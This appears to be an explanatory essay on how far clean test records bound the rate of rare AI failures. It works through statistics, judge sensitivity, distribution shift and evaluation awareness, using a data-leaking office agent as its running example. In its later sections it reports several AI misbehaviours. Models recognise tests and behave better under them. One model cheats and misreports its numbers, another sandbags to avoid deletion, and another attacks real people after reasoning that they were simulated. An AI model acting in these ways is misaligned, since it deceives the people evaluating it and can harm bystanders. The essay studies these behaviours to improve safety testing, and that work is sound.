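The assessor may be able to defend a value for π but have no idea how to spread the rest of the prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports and then completes it in whichever way gives the worst answer. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, for the chance of getting through future demands, the worst completion puts all the remaining probability on a single rate q. After t clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is then

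$$\frac{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-q)^{t+m}}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-q)^{t}}$$

The clean trials have already ruled out a q close to 1, and a q close to zero would probably leave future runs clean, so the worst value lies in between. With π at one half and 600 clean runs, the worst q for the next 600 runs is about 1 in 680, which gives an 83 percent chance that they will all be clean. For the next 6,000 runs, the guaranteed chance drops to about 60 percent, and it approaches the original 50 percent as the number of future runs grows.

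If we apply the same reasoning to "never" itself, the worst completion puts the remaining half of the prior on a rate so small that the trials had almost no chance of revealing it. The probability of "never" then stays at 50 percent, however many clean trials there are. A clean record supports predictions about a future roughly as long as the record, but confidence in "never" has to come from the evidence behind π.

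Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that no single prior is the cautious choice for every question. They also calculate how many more clean demands a cautious assessor needs. If the prior spreads probability evenly over all failure rates, 4,602 clean demands are enough to claim a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 without a failure. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that this even prior gives to three broad ranges of rates, the same claim takes between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands.

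More data of the same kind may not remove the dependence on the prior. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has moved to new operating conditions and completed 200 driving scenarios there without a failure. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises the assessor's confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off however many more are added. The prior assumptions help to set that ceiling. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can also make Bayesian assessments "extremely optimistic", and they show how to include doubts about that assumption in the calculation.

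A clean record supports only limited predictions, so one response is to extend use in stages. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the example of a new aircraft type, which might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. The test flights can't support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but together with a high probability of perfection they may support one for a small fleet over six months. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar staged policies for autonomous vehicles.

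A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Under worst-case assumptions about the other possible failure rates, the assessor must then expect a very high failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this sensitivity to one failure as realistic. When a product with a reputation for perfection fails, its operators normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the repaired product needs a new prior.

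These methods suit simple components better than language models. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that known fatal failures of autonomous vehicles suggest a failure rate above zero, so their makers should aim for "safe enough" instead of perfection. The case against assuming perfection is even stronger for a language model, because softmax gives every continuation some probability unless something outside the model removes it. An assessor would have no good reason to put half the prior probability on a leak rate of exactly zero for an unrestricted model, though the same prior might be reasonable for a filter with 50 lines of code.

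### How much a clean record should move the odds

An assessor who can't defend a full prior can still compare two specific rates. In Kaur's analysis, p<sub>u</sub> is an unacceptable rate and r·p<sub>u</sub> an acceptable one, with r equal to 0.5 if the developer claims to have halved the rate. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean record is the probability of that record at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one:

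$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^{n}$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ<sub>0</sub> gives the new odds, so if the ratio is close to 1, the assessor has learned almost nothing from the trials. In the earlier example of 520 clean prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent.

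How low the ratio has to be depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and O<sub>0</sub> the prior odds that the system is unsafe. Deployment is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher than that of delay, which means that the new odds must be at most 1/L. The new odds are O<sub>0</sub>Λ<sub>0</sub>, so the condition is

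$$\Lambda_0\le\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate, reaching τ takes 915 clean prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent. If other evidence had already lowered the odds of an unsafe system to 1 to 9, the requirement at 0.1 percent would drop to about 4,800.

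Kaur then asks which rates are out of reach for a developer who can afford at most N<sub>max</sub> independent trials. The boundary is approximately

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean record can halve the odds only if the unacceptable rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. To meet the stricter threshold of 0.01, which means cutting the odds to a hundredth, the rate must be above about 9 in 100,000. When the unacceptable rate is too low for a clean record to meet the chosen threshold, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

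Setting r to zero compares "never" with a single positive rate. A long enough clean record can favour "never" over any one rate the assessor names. But "never" has to be compared with every positive rate, and some rates will lie below the boundary whatever the budget.

Kaur also calculates that when 520 prompts are used to compare a rate of harmful outputs with half that rate, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful output if the higher rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. Both rates are positive, and one harmful output may be fewer than expected at either rate. But one confirmed harmful output is enough to disprove a claim that the system "never" produces them.

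### Arguments from how the system works

Confidence can come from understanding how a system works as well as from counting trials. Laplace used 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, a mask that excludes outside addresses or an account without permission to send mail outside the company gives a reason to expect no leaks by that route on any input, including untested ones.

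Trials are still useful for checking the premises of the argument. If the claim is that the agent's account can't send anything outside the company, testers should log in as the agent and try email, shared links, calendar invitations and every other route they can think of. They can learn more about the barrier from a dozen such attempts than from thousands of ordinary runs in which the agent never tries to send anything out.

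A mathematical proof can cover all inputs, but it shows only that a system meets its specification. This is why Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof. They describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 despite having plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The computer controlling the fuel pumps issued correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the flight warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. The error was in the requirements, so a proof that the software met them would not have prevented the emergency. Similarly, a proof that the company's mail server rejects every outside address would not keep mail from reaching a contractor on an internal mailing list.

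### Sampling only what the proof leaves open

A proof often covers most cases but not all. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine proof with sampling so that only the remaining cases need trials. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions and uses an automated solver to try to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout each region. It samples inputs only from regions where the solver fails. The uncertainty in the final estimate consists of the sampling error in the sampled regions and the total probability of the regions neither proved nor sampled.

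If the solver has proved that failures can occur only in a region of inputs with probability w, and the failure rate inside that region is p<sub>R</sub>, the overall failure rate is w·p<sub>R</sub>. To show with 95 percent confidence that this rate is below a limit ℓ, the testers need about 3w/ℓ clean trials from inside the region, instead of 3/ℓ from all inputs. For a limit of 1 in a billion, sampling alone takes 3 billion clean runs. With the proof, 3 million are enough if the region has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 are enough if its probability is 1 in a million. If w is below the limit, no trials are necessary.

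The office agent could benefit in the same way. Suppose the permission system lets it write to outsiders only in runs that begin with a supplier's message, and a proof rules out leaks in all other runs. Suppose also that runs beginning with a supplier's message make up 2 percent of the total. Showing that the overall leak rate is below 1 in 10,000 would normally take about 30,000 clean runs. With the proof, 600 are enough, provided testers draw them all from the runs that begin with a supplier's message.

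These savings depend on the solver making no errors and the testers knowing how often each kind of input occurs in use. Ray and Thakkar only calculated the figures for the 1-in-a-billion limit, but they tested the tool on 126 small programs from a software verification competition. The tool found the exact rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. Plain sampling found no exact rates, although its typical margin of error was smaller than the tool's.

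DiSE can handle a program that makes random choices if the random seed is treated as an input. But its solver works with simple integer arithmetic, which is very different from what a language model computes. For an AI product, it is more realistic to use this approach to prove properties of the ordinary code around the model, such as permission checks, and to sample the model's behaviour wherever that code allows the event.

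### The chance that the argument is wrong

If the proof covers everything, the calculated rate is zero, but only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this objection to calculations of very small risks in general. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

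A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion, and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If a catastrophe would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Calling the event impossible sets P(X | A) to zero but does not change the risk from a flawed argument.

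Ord and colleagues support the 1 in 1,000 figure with an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider in the United States, which put one risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found and corrected a gap in the argument.

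Retractions in medicine are a rough guide to errors in a permission system, and the probability of the event if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. But Littlewood and Rushby give a similar range for the probability that simple, carefully verified software is imperfect. They also report that British assessors often refuse to accept any failure probability below about 1 in 100,000.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument puts a risk close to zero, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. They also argue that a risk can be acceptable even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them fail together.

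Clean trials can serve as that second argument, because they put an upper bound on the leak rate even if the barrier doesn't work as its builders believe. If the argument for the office agent's barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the agent would then leak in 1 run out of 200, the probability of a leak in a given run is 1 in 200,000. An independent audit of the permissions would reduce the estimated chance of a flaw, and more clean runs would reduce the estimated leak rate if there is one.

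## Which trials count as evidence about real use?

If the barrier around the office agent failed, the company would have to rely on its upper limit of one leak in 200 runs. That limit is justified only if the 600 clean runs were independent and the judge would have noticed any leak. The scenarios must also have matched the agent's real work, and the agent must behave in use as it did in the tests. The formula gives the same number whether or not these conditions hold, so testers have to check them separately.

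### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten scenarios

The testers ran each of their 60 scenarios 10 times. If the agent handles a supplier's request for a list of buyers correctly once, it will probably do so the next nine times, because only the random draw differs. Nine new scenarios would be better evidence of how the agent handles other messages than these nine repeats are.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. A cluster here is the set of runs of one scenario, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

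$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}{p_D(1-p_D)}$$

If every scenario has the same leak rate, ρ is 0. If some scenarios always cause a leak and the others never do, ρ is 1. With m runs per cluster, the correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

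The office agent has 10 runs per cluster (m = 10). If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 600 runs are equivalent to about 109 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.5 to about 2.7 percent. Even weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In an example from Kaur, clusters of 25 prompts with a ρ of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29 percent of the nominal sample size.

The effective sample size is a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the zero-event bound depends on the probability of seeing no events at all. A *beta-binomial model* calculates that probability directly. It treats each scenario's rate as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that all m runs of a scenario are clean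 is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

Raising this to the 60th power and setting the result to 0.05 gives the bound for 60 scenarios.

| ρ | Effective runs | Bound from effective runs | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 316 | 0.94% | 0.71% |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Kaur recommends reporting both the ordinary exact bound on the actual count and a bound that models the dependence. But the beta distribution is also an assumption. If ρ is about 0.5 because a few scenarios cause a leak half the time and the rest never do, the bound is about 2.4 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

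Testers can avoid choosing a model by counting only scenarios. A scenario with rate p(x) produces ten clean runs with probability (1 − p(x))<sup>10</sup>, which is never more than 1 − p(x). The chance that 60 independently drawn scenarios all stay clean is therefore at most (1 − p<sub>D</sub>)<sup>60</sup>, and the 4.9 percent bound holds whatever ρ is. This is useful because testers can't estimate ρ from a clean record, in which every outcome is the same. They would need other data, such as tests of an earlier version that sometimes leaked.

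Scenarios can also be related to each other. Kaur points out that benchmark authors generate many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. If the company's 60 scenarios came from six templates, the cautious count would be six, and the bound would be 39 percent.

The same problem affects ordinary benchmark scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends calculating standard errors by cluster, for instance by grouping all questions about the same passage of text. On popular evaluations, the clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. Since variance is the square of the standard error, a factor of three corresponds to a design effect of nine. The method doesn't help when no trial succeeded, because the estimated standard error is then zero with or without clustering.

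Whether repeated runs of a scenario count in full depends on the claim. NIST's February 2026 *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. If the company makes a claim only about the average leak rate on its 60 scenarios, all 600 runs count and the 0.5 percent limit holds. If it makes a claim about the agent's work in general, it must also account for chance in which scenarios the testers wrote.

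For the wider claim, NIST demonstrates *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST used them on data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to separate the variation between questions from the inconsistency of answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83 percent on both word problems about tables and judgements of logical arguments. But they answered each table problem more consistently, and their performance varied more between table problems, so repeating a table problem would add less information than repeating a logical argument. Mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, though testers can check some of those assumptions against the data.

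If new scenarios take no more effort than repeats, the best way to bound the average rate is to run 600 different scenarios once each, which gives the 0.5 percent limit without any assumption about ρ. Repeats make sense when scenarios take a lot of work to write or when the testers want to know the rate for a particular scenario.

### Rates per prompt and rates per response

Clustering also makes it easy to report the wrong rate. Kaur discusses a test from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts at temperature 1, and four prompts drew at least one response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

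Users receive responses, however, and the card doesn't give how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Each of the four prompts produced one to five harmful responses, so the total is between 4 and 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, a sign of strong clustering.

The per-prompt rate also rises with the number of responses per prompt. A prompt with a 10 percent chance of a harmful response has a 41 percent chance of producing at least one in five attempts, and a 65 percent chance in ten. If no response had been harmful, the 328 prompts would have supported an upper limit of 0.9 percent on either rate. The lower limit of 0.18 percent per response, which is the figure for 1,640 independent trials, would have been justified only if ρ were zero.

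### Events that the judge misses

A record looks clean if the judge flags nothing, even if some runs contained a leak. Let s be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real events that it flags. The probability that a run contains a leak and the judge flags it is sp, so the zero-event bound applies to sp:

$$(1-sp)^n=\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U=\frac{1-\alpha^{1/n}}{s}\approx\frac{3}{ns}$$

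With 600 independent runs, the limit rises from 0.50 to 0.62 percent if the judge catches 80 percent of leaks, and to 5 percent if it catches 10 percent. The cautious limit based on 60 scenarios rises from 4.9 to 6.1 percent if the judge catches 80 percent of leaks.

To measure s, testers give the judge runs known to contain the event and count how many it flags. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations, using examples that staff had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating, because the monitor may miss other cases.

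The estimate of s, the judge's sensitivity, has its own sampling error. If the judge catches all of k independent known events, the lower 95 percent limit on s is 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>, so it takes 29 events to show a sensitivity of at least 90 percent and 59 to show 95 percent. Anthropic had only four known events when it searched its evaluation records for security incidents. In all four, a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during what was supposed to be a simulation. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four supports a sensitivity of at least 47 percent if the cases are independent, but they may not be, because they all came from evaluations built by the same partner.

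To keep the overall confidence at 95 percent, testers can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error each for the sensitivity s and the zero-event bound. Suppose the company's judge catches 50 of 50 known leaks. Its sensitivity is then at least 93 percent. Dividing the bound on flagged leaks, 0.61 percent, by 0.93 gives a bound on all leaks of about 0.66 percent.

Known events tend to be the ones that are easy to detect. People notice a spreadsheet attached to an email, but they may overlook customer names spread across several replies, and the judge may overlook them for the same reason. Testers can construct leaks of different kinds and measure s for each kind. If a judge catches 95 percent of leaks overall but none of the encoded ones, its results place no limit on how often encoded leaks occur.

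Deception is especially hard to score. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that detecting it often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Sensitivity measured on an older model may therefore overstate sensitivity on a newer one.

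False alarms make a record without flags harder to obtain, but they don't invalidate it. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs, an agent that never leaks has about a 0.24 percent chance of completing 600 runs without a flag. In practice, people review the flags and dismiss the false ones. The sensitivity of the whole procedure is then the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewers'. If the judge catches 90 percent of leaks and reviewers confirm 90 percent of those, the procedure catches 81 percent.

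Reviewers can be too quick to dismiss a grader's finding of cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to have bugs. A closer look showed that the model's code used different numbers from the ones the model claimed to have used.

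### Test inputs that differ from real ones

If an event never occurs in testing, that limits its rate only for the prompt distribution the testers used. Kaur shows with a simple example that the result can imply nothing about any other distribution. Suppose the event occurs on one group of inputs and no others, and that this group is extremely rare in the tests but makes up nearly all real use. The event will almost certainly not appear in the tests, but it will occur almost every time in real use.

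To transfer the bound, the testers need a *linking assumption* about how the two distributions are related. One option is to assume that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. If P(x) is the probability of input x in use and Q(x) its probability in the tests, then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,p(x)\;\le\;c\sum_x Q(x)\,p(x)$$

and the limit for real use is about 3c/n. If requests from suppliers make up 5 percent of the test runs and 20 percent of real runs, c is at least 4, which raises the office agent's limit from 0.5 to 2 percent.

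This doesn't work for inputs missing from the tests, because c is then infinite. If 2 percent of the company's messages are in French and the testers used only English, the agent could leak data in response to every French message. The limit then becomes about 2.5 percent, even if the other messages match the tests perfectly. Adding more English runs won't reduce the 2 percentage points for French.

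Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from users of a chat service. Prompts within each benchmark had a text similarity score of about 0.18 to 0.19 with each other, but only about 0.06 with the real queries. The two benchmarks were roughly as far from each other as from real use. The comparison shows that the benchmarks are not samples of ordinary use. It doesn't show how well they represent attackers, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and similar wording doesn't guarantee similar event rates.

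Testers often defend difficult or hostile prompts by saying that ordinary use is safer, which is also a linking assumption that needs evidence. Williams and colleagues examined real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

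Their alternative, *deployment simulation*, predicted the direction 92 percent of the time on the same cases. They take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. For the office agent, this would mean replaying last month's mail with outgoing messages intercepted.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which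 a statistical bound on the simulated rate would not have covered. They also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and several other kinds of use, so their rates apply most directly to the remaining traffic.

Testers can also define the prompt distribution precisely and limit their claim to it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The tester writes a program that generates random prompts, runs the system on a series of independent draws, and uses a statistical method such as the Clopper-Pearson interval to turn the results into a certificate. One certificate gives 95 percent confidence that the small model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of hostile prompts.

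The same approach works for whole conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues reproduce a design by Wang and others that links harmful questions of similar meaning in a network. A random path through the network supplies the questions for one conversation, which counts as a single trial. Prompts generated this way may share much of their wording, but the trials are still independent draws from the stated distribution. The certificate doesn't show whether real users or attackers resemble that distribution.

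### Systems that recognise a test

Even realistic inputs are poor evidence if the system detects the test and changes its behaviour. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional evaluation runs as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It seemed to identify most tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

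Models also sometimes suspect during a test that they are being evaluated. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 26.8 percent of runs in one group of alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. A model can recognize a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

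A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a clean record only if it changes what the model does. peralice added one line to a test in which cheating was tempting, to inform the model that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These are tentative results from a few days' work on one test.

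*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a bound from the audits for the effect of test awareness.

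Models can also do worse in evaluations than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect from a true one. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its performance more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

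Wrongly believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

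In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model can *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. A model that fails on purpose produces the same record of zero successes as one that lacks the skill. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. By November 2026, Brazilek and Ornament's *Plan B for Alignment* (2026) had cited results in which models performed worse on tests that seemed to concern safety than on tests that seemed to concern capabilities.

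More trials may not help if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose the office agent recognises a test with probability d and then never leaks, but otherwise leaks at the same rate p as in use. Its leak rate in tests is (1 − d)p, so n clean runs limit the real rate to about 3/(n(1 − d)). If d were 0.96, 600 independent clean runs would be consistent with a real leak rate of 12 percent, and the testers would need 25 times as many to bring the limit back down to 0.5 percent. If the agent recognised every test, no number of clean runs would limit the real rate.

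In practice testers seldom know d, and the tests the agent fails to recognise may not be typical of its work. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, testers can learn more about that policy by running more trials, but there is a fixed limit to what they can learn about the model's behaviour in use, however many trials they run.

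Making the test harder to recognise helps. In deployment simulation, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because they must also imitate the files, websites and services the agents use. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the responses of the agents' tools. When that model had access to the original code and to records of past responses, a model trying to tell the real run from the simulated one did no better than chance.

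### How test results go out of date

If a system never performed an action in a set of trials, that result applies to the version tested, with the instructions, tools and users it had. A model update can change, for every input, how often the system performs the action. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported AISI's results for a newer version of the model. The newer version completed a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Any earlier failures on that task no longer showed what the model could do.

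A new tool can make failures possible that earlier trials could not have revealed, even if the model stays the same. If the company's agent had no access to calendars during the 600 runs, none of those runs could have leaked data through an invitation. Once the agent gets calendar access, the old bound still covers runs that unfold as before, but it doesn't cover leaks through invitations. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that although their forecasts worked across several similar models, this is not evidence that the forecasts would hold up if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

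Rates can change without a new model or an obvious new feature. Users find new tasks and ask about different things in different seasons, and operators adjust the system's instructions. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the instructions during those periods complicate the comparison, but the result suggests that testers should sample inputs from the most recent use available.

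The company can also keep scoring a random sample of the agent's real runs after release. These runs reflect current use, with the current model and tools, and contain no artificial signs of a test. Each month's sample provides a new bound, subject to the same limits on clustering and scoring. However, this method only detects leaks after they happen.

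## How low must the rate be for a system used millions of times?

Suppose the office agent's 600 clean runs meet all of these conditions, so the company can claim a leak rate of at most 0.5 percent per run. If customers run the agent a million times, this limit still allows 5,000 leaks. To judge a whole deployment, the company also needs the *deployment volume*, N, the number of times the system will run during the period the claim covers.

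### From one run to a whole deployment

As in testing, the chance that the event never occurs in N independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance that it occurs at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

The expected number of events is Np. When Np is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one event, but as Np grows, it increasingly exceeds that chance.

| Expected number of events (Np) | Chance of at least one |
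|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |

Angell and colleagues consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output per day by the expected number, which is 1. The chance is actually 63 percent, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful output.

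The expected count is Np even if the runs are related. Suppose a single newsletter makes the agent leak data in every mailbox that receives it. The leaks then come in bunches, which lowers the chance of any leak without changing the average number. The chance of at least one event is never more than Np, regardless of how the runs are related.

### Fifty-eight clean trials for every use

Suppose the company wants to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that there is at most a 5 percent chance of any leak in N runs. The leak rate must then be low enough that (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> is at least 0.95. A clean record of n trials gives an upper limit on p at which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is exactly 0.05. Taking logarithms of both conditions and dividing one by the other gives

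$$n=N\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4\,N$$

A million runs therefore require about 58 million clean trials. The existing 600 clean trials would support the claim for only the next ten runs. If the company doesn't want to assume that the real runs are independent, it can require Np to be at most 0.05, which takes about 60N clean trials. The trials must still be independent.

| Highest acceptable chance of any event in N uses | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
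|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3N |
| 10% | 28N |
| 5% | 58N |
| 1% | 298N |

If the company ran as many test trials as the deployment will have uses (n = N), it could claim only that the chance of a leak is at most 95 percent.

A Bayesian calculation gives a smaller number. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time t<sub>0</sub> without failing. For an assessor who starts out in a particular kind of "complete ignorance", the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

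$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

As under Laplace's rule of succession, the program has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For a 95 percent chance of no failure, the failure-free time so far, t<sub>0</sub>, must be 19 times the period ahead, t. That corresponds to 19N clean trials before N uses. The figure is lower than 58N because the assessor averages over the possible failure rates instead of guarding against the highest rate consistent with the record. It also depends on the prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. An assessor with good reason to expect failures to be rare would need fewer clean trials.

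Testing a claim about a whole deployment would take about 19 times as much computation as the deployment itself under the Bayesian calculation, and about 58 times as much under the 58N rule, because a test run of a language model takes about as much computation as a real run. Someone must also score each test run. Releasing the agent in stages doesn't avoid this, because under the 58N rule each stage could have only one fifty-eighth as many runs as the agent has completed so far without a failure.

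The claim the company needs depends on how bad one event would be. If it can tolerate occasional leaks, about 30,000 trials without a leak will support a limit of 1 in 10,000 runs, which allows up to 100 leaks per million runs on average. If a single event would be catastrophic, the company needs a claim about the whole deployment, and trials alone can't support that. It will need other evidence, such as a barrier that blocks the event.

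### What earlier engineers concluded

Engineers had the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Some civil aviation equipment had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, but nobody could show by testing that a system met this target. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the target is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

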